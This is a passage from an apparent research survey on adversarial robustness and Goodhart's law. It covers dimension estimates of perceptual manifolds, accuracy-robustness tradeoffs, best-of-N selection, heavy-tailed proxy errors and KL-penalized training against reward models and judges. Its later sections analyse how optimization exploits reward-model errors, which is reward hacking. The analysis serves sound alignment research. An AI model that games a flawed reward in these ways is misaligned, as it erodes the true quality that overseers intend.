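The work above looks at the data, whereas Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli attribute the problem to the set of inputs that a network accepts as members of a class. They define a network's *perceptual manifold* for a class as the set of all inputs that the network confidently assigns to that class. They hypothesize that this set has so many dimensions that it passes close to every point in the input space. Any photograph of a truck would then be close to an input that the network confidently classifies as a cat.

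They sampled the set with the same search that had turned coloured static into "cats" and "trucks". The search is a form of gradient ascent that starts from pixel values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and takes small steps in the direction that most increases the log probability of the chosen class. For ImageNet, it stopped at a probability of 80% instead of 90%.

Two estimates of dimension used up to a million samples per class. The first was the participation ratio, which is high when the samples vary about equally in all directions. The second used the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the share of samples whose second neighbour is more than μ times as far away as the first is μ^(−d). With μ = 1.1, that is 15% of samples in 20 dimensions and practically none in 1,000, so d can be estimated from this share. For large d, this method needs an impossibly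 large number of samples and gives only a lower bound.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of 3,072 dimensions, compared with 10 to 20 for photographs of a single class. For a standard ImageNet network, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for the photographs. For CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text, it was over 135,000. CLIP's samples looked like static both for sensible descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters.

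Since volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch "exponential misalignment". They illustrate the link to adversarial examples with a simple model, in which the accepted set is a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions and typical radius R, centred on a random point in the cube of pixel values. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is then about

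(n − d)/6 + (max{0, √(d/6) − R})².

The first term is the squared distance along directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. For n = 3,072, it falls from 509 when d = 20 to 2 when d = 3,060. But the second term vanishes only if the ellipsoid's radius is large enough, at least 22.6 when d = 3,060. In this model, then, adding dimensions brings the set close to a random image only if the set is also large. A ball with all 3,072 dimensions and a radius of 1 is still at a squared distance of about 468 from a random image.

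The hypothesis predicts that the set of inputs a network accepts has lower dimension in more robust networks. Salvatore and colleagues checked this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by robust accuracy. Dimension fell as robust accuracy rose from 0% to over 70%, although nobody had trained the networks to reduce it. The most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250. The average squared distance from static to the accepted set rose from nearly zero to about 600. ImageNet networks showed the same pattern.

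A few samples from the most robust networks looked like a horse, a dog or a deer, and these came from classes with participation ratios between 80 and 140. A network with 43% robust accuracy still produced only static, with participation ratios from about 1,400 to 3,000. The participation ratio and the neighbour estimate do not always agree. For the class that produced the recognizable dog, they were 133 and 2,138 respectively.

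### Dimension inherited from the static

The search begins with static, which varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If the network accepts inputs very close to every starting point, the search moves each point only a short way, and the finished samples are still almost entirely static. Their estimated dimension will be nearly full, whatever the shape of the set the network accepts. In that case, the high estimate is a result of the closeness, not its cause.

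The numbers fit this reading very well. The participation ratio is biased downward when samples are few, as Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*. For pure static in n dimensions, N samples give a ratio of about n/(1 + n/N). With a million samples, that is 3,063 for CIFAR-10 images and about 131,000 for the larger ones. The reported values for the standard networks are about 3,060 and just over 130,000, so static that no network had altered would have given practically the same result.

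One of the paper's appendices also supports this. For standard networks, the samples' variances along their principal directions cluster tightly around 0.1, close to the variance of the starting noise, which is 1/12 (about 0.083) in every direction.

A control in another appendix starts the search from photographs of other classes instead of static. The distances to the accepted set were slightly shorter and correlated strongly with those found when starting from static, so the closeness is not peculiar to static. But Salvatore and colleagues don't report the dimension of the samples that started from photographs, which would settle whether those samples also kept the dimension of their starting points. An informal replication started from images of a single uniform colour and got a participation ratio of about 3. Uniform colours vary in exactly three ways (red, green and blue), so these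 samples seem to have kept the dimension of their starting points.

Strictly, the accepted set has full dimension for every network, robust or not. Because a network's output changes continuously with its input, a network that gives an image a probability above 90% does the same for every image in some small ball around it, and that ball has all 3,072 dimensions. To withstand perturbations, a network needs these balls to be larger. The estimates can therefore only describe how a particular collection of samples is spread out.

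The comparison with people has a similar flaw. People still see a cat when a photograph of one has a little static on it, so the set of images they accept as cats also has full dimension. The figures of 10 to 20 are for the photographs people take. If we shrink cat photographs to the middle quarter of the frame and fill the rest with strong static, anyone would still see the cats. But by a rough calculation, the participation ratio rises to about 250, the same as for the most robust networks.

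The correlation across the 18 networks is harder to dismiss, because a longer search doesn't automatically lower the participation ratio. If a network accepted any image with enough of one fixed pattern, the search would add that pattern to each starting image, and the samples would still vary like static in every other direction, however much of the pattern the network required. The lower values for robust networks therefore show that their samples contain strong patterns that differ from sample to sample, but not that the accepted set has collapsed onto a thin surface. Keeping all the static and adding ten such patterns, each with a variance of 30, lowers the participation ratio from 3,072 to 34.

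The evidence is also only correlational. Adversarial training changes a network in many ways, and it could lower the measured dimension and raise robust accuracy without either causing the other. A better test would be to lower the dimension by some other method and see whether robustness improves.

The study establishes that nearly any image of static has another image a short distance away that standard networks classify as a cat with over 90% confidence. A search that maximizes a network's score, starting far from all real photographs, is therefore unlikely to end near one.

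### Errors among realistic inputs

Unconstrained directions can't explain errors on inputs that the data could have produced. The two-spheres network made such errors in a task with no unconstrained directions. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) looked for errors both on and off the data surface in images. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) summarizes their results as showing that ordinary adversarial examples leave the surface, while those that stay on it are generalization errors, the same kind of mistake a network makes on new test images. Salvatore and colleagues cite the second finding as proof that brittleness off the surface can't be the full explanation.

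The two kinds of error need different remedies. More training examples from the same source show the network more of the data surface and should reduce its errors there, as they did on the spheres. They give it almost no information about directions in which none of the examples vary, so developers have to correct those errors by supplying altered inputs, as adversarial training does, or by limiting how strongly the network can react. Robust training seems to have most of its effect off the surface. According to *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), earlier experiments found that several forms of robust training produced networks that were robust to off-surface changes.

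Kindermans and Staats found a 90% drop in obvious mistakes, which suggests that off-surface errors are probably much more common than on-surface ones among small perturbations. Their task was artificial, so they knew exactly which inputs it could produce. Nobody knows this for photographs, so researchers have to approximate the surface, often with a trained image generator. An error that seems to lie on the surface may therefore be slightly off the true surface, in a direction that the generator got wrong.

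## Whether robustness must cost accuracy, data or model size

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its input, but usually also less accurate on unaltered images. Researchers disagree about whether this loss of accuracy is avoidable. Robustness may also require more training examples or a larger model, and in the best-known theorems both requirements grow with dimension.

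### One reliable clue and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, describe an artificial task in which a robust classifier must lose some accuracy. Each input has a label of +1 or −1. Its first feature equals the label 95% of the time. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean η times the label and standard deviation 1.

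If η is small, a single weak feature predicts the class only slightly better than chance. But averaging d of them reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√d, so the average has the right sign with probability Φ(η√d), where Φ is the normal distribution function. With η = 3/√d, that probability is 99.87%, well above the reliable feature's 95%. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 2η toward the other class gives the average the same distribution it has in that class, which reduces its accuracy to 0.13%.

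| Weak features | Accuracy of one alone | Accuracy of their average | Shift per feature that reverses it | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61.8% | 99.87% | 0.60 | 6 |
| 3,072 | 52.2% | 99.87% | 0.11 | 6 |
| 150,528 | 50.3% | 99.87% | 0.015 | 6 |

The total distance is always 6, so extra dimensions help the attacker only by spreading the change more thinly. With more than 36 weak features, the shift in each feature is less than 1, which is too small to reverse the sign of the reliable feature. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature is then 95% accurate with or without an attack.

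No classifier can be both very accurate and robust here. Consider inputs whose first feature is +1 but whose weak features follow the distribution of class −1. In ordinary data, these are the 5% of class −1 with a misleading first feature. A classifier with 99% accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of them, so it must label the rest −1. Under attack, 95% of class +1 look exactly like these inputs. The classifier labels at most a fifth of those correctly, which limits its robust accuracy to 19%. At 99.9% ordinary accuracy, the limit is 1.9%.

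The noise in the weak features has to be independent. If the features were copies of one another, like the pixels of an enlarged digit, averaging them would gain nothing. In this task, d is the ambient dimension and nearly equals the intrinsic dimension.

A model that scores essays might also combine thousands of weak signs of quality, such as word choice and sentence length. Using them all would bring its scores closer to people's on ordinary essays, but an optimizer could change every sign to raise the score without improving the essay.

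Robust training does not always lower accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training made networks less accurate on unaltered images when they were trained on full datasets, but more accurate when they were trained on few examples, most clearly on handwritten digits. A scorer trained on a small number of human judgements might therefore lose no accuracy, as long as the changes it learns to ignore don't affect the correct score.

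### Training on labels that look wrong

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) showed that real photographs contain weak clues of this kind. The researchers chose a new class for each CIFAR-10 training image, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and labeled it with the new class. A person might still see a dog in an image labeled "cat". The researchers then trained a fresh network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

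When they chose the new classes at random, the network got 63.3% of the test photographs right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. When they relabelled by a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a cat, it got 43.7% right.

The lower figure is the stronger evidence. When a fixed rule assigns the labels, everything a person can see in the training images points to the wrong class, so a network that learned from visible content would classify real dogs as cats. With random labels, the alteration may add a little visible content of the new class, and Gabriel Goh found that this could account for a small amount of accuracy.

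So photographs contain patterns that people do not notice, that predict the class of new images, and that a small change can reverse. More data of the same kind would not make these patterns less useful to a network for classifying images, and the same is true of the faint clues that Haldar, Xing and Song studied.

These features are probably not the whole explanation. Ilyas and colleagues cite adversarial examples, constructed by Preetum Nakkiran, that do not exploit them and from which a network can't learn anything useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also objects that Ilyas and colleagues measured usefulness under only one way of training, and proposes testing it across several. Research groups that were initially sceptical did replicate and extend the experiment itself, according to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020).

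Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on the images relabelled by the fixed rule. The designs that learned more from these images were easier to fool with attacks made for the original network. This is another reason to doubt that a second scorer trained on the same judgements would catch the first scorer's errors.

### Are the classes far enough apart?

The tradeoff between accuracy and robustness may be avoidable even when data contain fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues themselves describe a task in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists but ordinary training finds a fragile one. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argues that the same is true of image classification.

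"A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness" measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image of another class, defining distance as the largest difference at any coordinate. The smallest such distance in CIFAR-10 was 0.212, nearly seven times the usual perturbation limit of 0.031. In each of the other three datasets, it was at least three times the usual limit for that dataset, after a handful of duplicates and very noisy images were removed.

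If classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest member is robust to every perturbation up to r. This is similar to the separation result of Pal and colleagues. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, or 27 eight-bit steps, while attacks are normally limited to eight. The classes in the task of Tsipras and colleagues have no such gap, because they are drawn from normal distributions, which overlap.

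This result is weaker than it sounds, because the rule requires knowing every possible member of each class, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only samples. Random static would pass the same test. Suppose 50,000 static images of CIFAR-10 size were labeled by coin toss. By a rough calculation, even the two most similar images would differ by about 0.9 at some coordinate. The classes would be very well separated, but nobody could predict the label of a new image.

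Their evidence about training is more convincing. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood attack on about 93% of its training images but only 44% of test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, reduced this overfitting. On photographs of house numbers, it raised one method's accuracy under attack from 54% to 62% and its ordinary accuracy from 92% to 94%. At least part of the observed tradeoff therefore comes from training. But on CIFAR-10, the best result with dropout was only 52% under attack.

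The separation argument is hard to apply to human preferences. Answers can differ in quality by any amount, so some pairs will be arbitrarily close to a tie, and people often disagree about those.

### The cost in examples

Poor results on new images suggest a shortage of data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robustness can require far more examples than accuracy. Their main model has two classes with means θ and −θ in d dimensions. Each coordinate of θ is about 1 in size, and each coordinate of an input has independent noise with standard deviation σ = c·d^(1/4), where c is a small constant.

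One labelled example x is enough for 99% accuracy. The classifier uses x multiplied by its label as its weights. When it scores a new input, the terms from θ add up to about d and the noise adds up to about σ²√d = c²d, so the noise is smaller by the same constant factor in any number of dimensions.

But most of each weight is noise, and an attacker can exploit all of it. The weights average about 0.8σ in size, so by the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, changing each coordinate by ε can move the score by about 0.8εσd. This cancels the correct score once ε is about 1/σ, and because σ grows with d, this threshold shrinks as d grows. If the classifier knew θ exactly, the attacker would need an ε close to 1. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, so robustness to changes of size ε takes about ε²σ² examples, which is proportional to ε²√d.

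With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, any learning algorithm produces a classifier that is wrong about half the time under attack. Going from 3,072 to 150,528 dimensions multiplies √d by seven. But with enough data, a classifier in this model can be both accurate and robust, unlike in the task of Tsipras and colleagues.

Here too the data vary independently in every coordinate, so the ambient and intrinsic dimensions are equal. For photographs the relevant dimension is presumably somewhere between the two, but the theorem does not show where. The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the type of data. Schmidt and colleagues study a second model in which every coordinate is either −1 or +1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but first rounding each coordinate to the nearer of the two values removes small perturbations, so the extra examples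 are no longer needed. The same probably holds for handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white.

If human preferences resemble the first model, developers could collect enough judgements for a scorer to do well on new comparisons but far too few for it to withstand an optimizer.

Unlabelled examples are much easier to collect than judgements, and Głuch and Urbanke prove that they can improve robustness. Their method divides the input space at random into small cells and gives each cell the label that an existing classifier most often assigns to the unlabelled examples in it. A small perturbation changes the answer only if it moves the input across a cell wall. In high dimensions most points are near a wall, so the guarantee requires the gap between classes to be at least about d times the perturbation. If the data lie on a suitably smooth surface, the surface's intrinsic dimension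 replaces d. The method might also need an impractical number of examples to cover the relevant cells.

### The cost in parameters

A different theorem concerns model size. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) consider a model with p adjustable parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions. They measure smoothness by the *Lipschitz constant* L, the most that the output can change per unit of distance anywhere in the input space. They prove that L is at least √(nd/p), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. About n parameters are enough to fit the examples, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd parameters.

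The proof is short if the labels are random and equal to +1 or −1:

1. Take one function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before anyone sees the data. If the inputs are concentrated, its outputs are nearly all close to their average.
2. The function therefore can't often be near both +1 and −1. It takes at least one of these values with probability at most about exp(−d/L²).
3. The chance that it fits all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
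4. A model with p parameters of limited size can represent only about e^p distinguishable functions. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L².

The bound is close to the best possible. A model can store every training input with its label and place a smooth bump of the right height at each input, which takes n(d + 1) parameters. A smooth fit thus needs roughly as many parameters as there are numbers in the training set.

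The d in this law measures how concentrated the inputs are and need not equal the number of pixels, so Bubeck and Sellke suggest using a smaller effective dimension for real images. For ImageNet they guess a few thousand, which would require 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had at most a billion. They call this estimate highly speculative. With the intrinsic dimension of about 40 that Pope and colleagues estimated, the law would require around 600 million parameters, and some of those networks would already have been large enough.

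Without the concentration assumption, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) obtains a bound of √(n/p), which no longer depends on the dimension. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, keeps the factor d under a weaker form of concentration, but only for models with at most about 16 parameters per example, far fewer than most modern networks have. Peter also cites work on one type of network that stays fragile however many parameters it has, so adding parameters does not always make a network robust.

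The law also applies only to models that fit the noise in their labels. Stopping training before that point avoids the need for a larger model, and Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which early stopping helped. This matters for human judgements, which are noisy because people disagree. Suppose a reward model learns from 100,000 comparisons with an effective dimension of 1,000. The law requires about 100 million parameters, and many reward models have more. Size is then unlikely to be the obstacle, and developers would do better to avoid fitting the disagreements or to collect more judgements.

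### Robust accuracy in 2026

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compares 186 networks from the RobustBench ranking with ordinary networks. The most robust ones score as follows, where CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 classes:

| Dataset | Limit per colour value | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
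| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The newest network in the ranking dates from 2024, so progress seems to have slowed or moved to other benchmarks. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images have the same number of coordinates, yet robust accuracy differs by 30 points, so the number and similarity of the classes evidently matter a lot.

The last column overstates how much accuracy is lost to robustness, because the best ordinary networks also differ from the robust ones in design. Robust networks are on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, and 8.5 on ImageNet, than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. Only two of the 186 robust networks were more accurate than their counterparts, both by less than half a point.

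Much of the progress came from more data. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 73.71% on CIFAR-10 by training on hundreds of millions of artificial images, which fits the argument of Schmidt and colleagues. They also trained networks of many sizes on datasets of varying size and quality, and fitted a formula to the results. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data, and that matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network used. Such a long extrapolation could easily be wrong, and a better training method would change these predictions.

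Some of the remaining error comes from invalid images in the benchmark. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 altered images that the best network had misclassified. They judged 727 of them invalid, because the original object was no longer recognizable or the image now showed something else. Excluding these raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%. Invalid images account for about 7 of the network's 26 percentage points of error.

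The people would have scored about 90% on the full benchmark, assuming they got every other image right. This is close to the predicted plateau, which is suggestive, but the figure is based on three people who all worked on the study.

### Ignoring changes that matter

Robust training can make a network ignore changes that matter, as the invalid images illustrate. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) searched for such cases. They altered each handwritten digit to look more like the most similar digit of another class, within limits that robust networks should withstand. Forty people then labelled the results.

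Changing about 26 of the 784 pixels altered the digit people saw in 55% of cases, and changing every pixel by up to 0.3 did so in 21%. When the second kind of change altered the digit people saw, the robust networks almost always kept the old label, which was now wrong.

The ordinary network was also wrong on all of them, so this test does not show that robust training made matters worse. The pixel-by-pixel changes give some evidence that it can. The ordinary network agreed with people on 54% of the successful changes, while a network designed to withstand changes to a few pixels agreed on only 38%. That is a difference of around nine images out of about 55, and some other robust networks did no worse than the ordinary one.

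These digits also show a problem with the separation argument, which is that the distance between existing images overstates how far an image is from the nearest one that people would label differently. Yang and colleagues found that digits of different classes are at least 0.737 apart, so their nearest-member rule would keep its answer under any change of up to 0.37. But a change of 0.3 was enough to make people see some digits as different ones.

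No single limit on distance can fix this. Jacobsen and colleagues show a photograph of a tennis ball and a strawberry in which removing the ball is a smaller change, measured by total distance, than adding noise that nobody can see. The same problem arises with text. Developers might train a scorer to give similar scores to answers that differ by a word or two, so that trivial rewording can't raise the score. But if one of those words is "not" in a warning about mixing two medicines, the score should change a lot.

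## From small perturbations to unrestricted maximization

The theorems about nearby errors cover only inputs close to a good one, so they don't establish how good a proxy's highest-scoring input is. Suppose a scorer of essays is never wrong by more than 0.01. A tiny edit can still reverse its ranking of two nearly equal essays, so the scorer has errors close to almost every essay. But in any number of dimensions, the essay with the highest score is at most 0.02 worse than the best essay, because its score is at least as high and neither score is off by more than 0.01.

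Suppose an image scorer gives each image its true value, from 0 to 1, plus 0.01 for every unit of distance to the nearest photograph. A perturbation of total distance 1 adds at most 0.01 to a photograph's score, so small attacks achieve almost nothing. No two 32 by 32 images are more than 55 apart, so the bonus never exceeds 0.55 and the top-scoring image has a true value of at least 0.45. The scorer fails on 224 by 224 images because they can be much farther from any photograph, even though the bonus per unit of distance is the same. At that size, static made only of zeros and ones is about 194 or more from any photograph, so it scores at least 1.9, higher than every photograph.

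### A linear example

We can calculate the effect of dimension exactly in a linear example. The optimizer may choose any d-dimensional vector x of length 1. The true value is the dot product u·x, where u also has length 1, so the best choice is x = u, with a true value of 1. The proxy is (u + e)·x, where each coordinate of the error e is 0.1 or −0.1 and e is perpendicular to u.

The proxy is highest when x points along u + e. Since e has length 0.1√d, u + e has length √(1 + 0.01d), and the true value of this x is

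1/√(1 + 0.01d).

| d | Length of e | True value at the proxy's maximum | The same, if moving along e does harm | Test correlation, data varying in 10 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.30 | −0.15 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.10 | −0.40 | 0.95 |

The last column shows why an ordinary test can miss the problem. Suppose real inputs vary in only ten of the coordinates, and u lies within those ten. Then only ten of the errors affect the scores of real inputs, and the proxy's correlation with the true value is 1/√1.1, or 0.95, for every d. The optimizer can also exploit errors in the remaining, unconstrained directions, which the test cannot detect because real inputs do not vary there. If real inputs varied equally in all d directions, the test correlation would equal the true value at the proxy's maximum, so the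 test would predict the failure.

At d = 10,000 the optimizer's choice has a true value of only 0.10, but this is still better than a random x, whose true value is about 0.01 in size. Optimization does harm only if the true value falls as x moves along e, as image quality falls when static is added. The fourth column shows the true value minus half the squared distance moved along e, with the proxy unchanged. The result is negative once d is above about 480. This penalty is also hard to detect on real inputs. They barely move along e, so at d = 10,000 it never lowers their true value by more than 0.0005.

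A linear proxy has the same slope everywhere, so the same errors cause both local and global failure. At d = 10,000, a step of 0.1 along e raises the score by 1, which is as much as the difference between a worthless input and the best one. The constant slope may be why results about small perturbations seem to carry over easily to unrestricted search. A nonlinear proxy's slope near good inputs can differ from its slope elsewhere.

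The decline with d depends on each coordinate's error staying at 0.1 as d grows. If the length of e stays at 0.32 instead, the true value at the proxy's maximum is 0.95 regardless of d.

Either assumption can be realistic. The random weights left over from a network's starting values have a total length of about 1 for any number of inputs, so the total error is fixed. But if a developer estimates the weights by linear regression from n noisy examples, with independently varying coordinates and n much larger than d, each weight has an error of about σ/√n, where σ is the noise in the labels. The total error is then about σ√(d/n), so keeping it constant requires a number of examples proportional to d.

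### Choosing the best of N candidates

Many systems generate N candidates and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. If the candidates' errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the largest error grows as

σ√(2 ln N).

The formula gives 3.7σ for a thousand candidates and 5.3σ for a million. These values are slightly too high, since the true average for a thousand is 3.2σ. The formula does not include the number of dimensions, so a thousand long essays produce no larger errors than a thousand single numbers whose errors have the same distribution.

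Dimension matters if the optimizer can search every combination of coordinate values. With k options for each of d coordinates, N is k^d, and the formula becomes σ√(2d ln k), which grows as √d. For passages of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, it gives 47σ. The formula assumes that the errors of different candidates are independent, and correlated errors have a smaller maximum. The linear example still comes close to the formula. If every coordinate of x must be either 1/√d or −1/√d, the proxy's largest error is √d standard deviations, compared with 1.18√d from the formula.

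*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this to errors with heavier tails, where extreme errors are more common. If the chance of an error above x falls roughly as exp(−x^θ), the largest of N errors grows as (ln N)^(1/θ). In a search over every combination, ln N is proportional to d, so the largest error grows faster with dimension when the tails are heavier: as √d for normal errors (θ = 2), d for exponential ones (θ = 1) and d² for θ = ½.

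A continuous search space has infinitely many candidates, so Zhang and colleagues count how many small balls are needed to cover it. They measure the distance between two candidates by how much the error can differ between them, so directions along which the error does not change do not increase the count. The relevant d is therefore the number of directions in which the search can move and the error varies. An optimizer that adjusts ten inputs of an image generator searches a ten-dimensional set, even if each image has 150,528 coordinates.

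A large error in the winning candidate does not make it a bad one. Suppose the true value and the error are independent and normal, with standard deviations σ_V and σ_X. A candidate with score s, measured from the average, then has an expected true value of

s · σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²).

This always increases with s. If the errors are ten times as large as the differences in true value, best-of-N gains about a tenth of what a perfect scorer would gain, the same factor of 0.10 as in the linear example at d = 10,000. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the correlation between score and true value among the top candidates falls to zero in this case, but extremely slowly.

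If the true value and the proxy's error are jointly normal, harder selection can raise the average true value even when the two are not independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, let a be the variance of the true value, b the variance of the error, and c their covariance. Candidates with scores above a high threshold m then have an average true value of about m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c), which increases with m whenever the proxy and the true value are positively correlated.

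### When extreme errors are common

With other error distributions, harder selection may stop helping. Suppose we keep only candidates that score above a threshold t. A candidate with true value v passes if its error is above t − v. The table shows how many times more likely a candidate with true value 1 is to pass than one with true value 0. The normal errors have standard deviation 1. The chance of an error above x is e^(−x) for the exponential distribution and x^(−3) for the power law.

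| Threshold | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 310 million | 2.7 | 1.2 |

With normally distributed errors, raising the threshold increasingly favours good candidates. With exponential errors, their advantage stays the same, and the true value of the selected candidates levels off. With power-law errors, the advantage disappears, because almost every candidate that passes a very high threshold does so through an extreme error, whatever its true value.

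El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove results of this kind for a true value spread evenly between 0 and 1. With power-law errors, the average true value of the selected candidates first rises as selection tightens, then falls back to the population average. They estimate that a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 can become counterproductive once we select fewer than the top 14% of candidates, and that selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. The outcome depends on which tail is heavier. If the true value has a heavier power-law tail than the error, the proxy becomes more reliable among top candidates.

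In their simulation of a recommender system, the proxy failed under maximization even though the system had only one adjustable number, which set how strongly it responded to users' feedback. The proxy, a measure of user satisfaction, underestimated how far past recommendations shift what users ask for. Over 100,000 random settings, its correlation with true satisfaction was 0.8. But the setting with the highest measured satisfaction, 61,099, had a true satisfaction of only 986, while the best available setting had a true satisfaction of 56,539.

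Selection can push the true value below average if the error depends on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the true value of the selected candidates falls without limit. At every level of true value, the errors average zero and have the same variance, but extreme errors are more common among worse candidates. Majka and El-Mhamdi give another case, in which the true value falls to its minimum of zero as the threshold rises. In this case, a lighter tail makes the true value fall faster, because an extreme error is then even stronger evidence of a low true value.

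Light tails are not enough either. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe a true value that follows a normal distribution and a proxy that makes normal errors only when the true value is between −1 and 1. The highest scores then come almost entirely from that range, so selection can't push the true value higher. (They give its limit as 0, but it should be 1, since the better candidates in the range still need smaller errors to pass.)

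### Penalizing distance from the original model

Developers who train a language model to score well on a reward model usually add a penalty for moving away from the original language model. The standard penalty is the *KL divergence*. To compute it, we divide the probability of each of the new model's responses by its probability under the original model, take the logarithm of this ratio, and average over the responses. Training maximizes the average score minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

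Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail completely when errors have heavy tails, which here means heavier than any exponential. If the original model's scores have such a tail, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some model reaches the target within the limit. The proof constructs one:

1. Take all responses that score above a high threshold t, and raise their total probability to c/t. Scale down the rest slightly.
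2. These responses score at least t, so they add at least about c to the average score.
3. The KL cost is roughly (c/t) · ln((c/t)/p), where p is their original probability.
4. With a heavy tail, −ln p grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero as t rises.

For p = t^(−3) and c = 10, the divergence is about 0.15 at a threshold of 1,000 and 0.0003 at a threshold of a million. If the scores were instead normally distributed with standard deviation 1, raising the average by 10 would require a divergence of at least 50. At the threshold of a million, the new model gives ordinary responses 99.999% of the time, so its true value is practically unchanged if the true value has a light tail. The theorem shows that such models exist but, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, not that training will find one.

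Errors that are light-tailed and independent of the true value are much less of a problem. The best model under the penalty multiplies each response's original probability by e^(score/β), up to a constant. If the score is V + X, where V is the true value and X the error, this factor is e^(V/β) · e^(X/β). Because V and X are independent, the error factor doesn't affect the average V, which rises exactly as it would with a perfect scorer and the same β. If V has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises its average without limit. Kwa and colleagues state this for all light tails, but the argument works only for tails that fall faster than any exponential. With exponential errors, the average score becomes infinite at some β above zero, when the average true value may still be modest.

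Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. For one of them, they searched for strings of text with extreme scores. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. It was so improbable that a model producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 from the original, for a gain in average score of about 0.02. Choosing the best of 1.7 million ordinary responses has the same divergence. Since optimization against reward models reduces true value in experiments, they suspect that errors depend on the true value. Their search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, so it may also have missed higher scores.

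Zhang and colleagues propose replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in a response's probability much more heavily. Best-of-N has a similar limit, because it can't make any response more than N times as likely. They prove that both methods limit how much the average proxy score can rise under heavy tails of the form exp(−x^θ). The limit applies only to the proxy score. If the errors have a much heavier tail than the true value and are independent of it, very hard selection still brings the average true value back to where it was before selection.

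A score with an upper limit can fail too. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study a model that gives a bad response with probability ε, and a judge that prefers bad responses to good ones by a margin γ. Training with a KL penalty raises the share of bad responses to

εe^(γ/β) / (1 − ε + εe^(γ/β)).

Suppose ε is 1 in 10,000 and γ is 1. On the original model's responses, the judge's mean squared error is only 0.0004. After training, 1.5% of responses are bad at 1/β = 5, 69% at 1/β = 10 and 99.7% at 1/β = 15.

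Dimension doesn't appear in this formula, but a large output space can make the judge much harder to repair. Suppose there are 1,000 different bad responses, all equally likely, and each human label corrects the judge only on the exact response labelled. Dandapanthula and colleagues' theorem implies that labelling even 18 million of the original model's responses would very probably leave some bad ones uncorrected. If developers instead draw the responses from a distribution that covers what optimization might produce, about 20,000 labels are enough. Real judges generalize from one response to similar ones, so they should need fewer labels in both cases.

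### Why true value can rise and then fall

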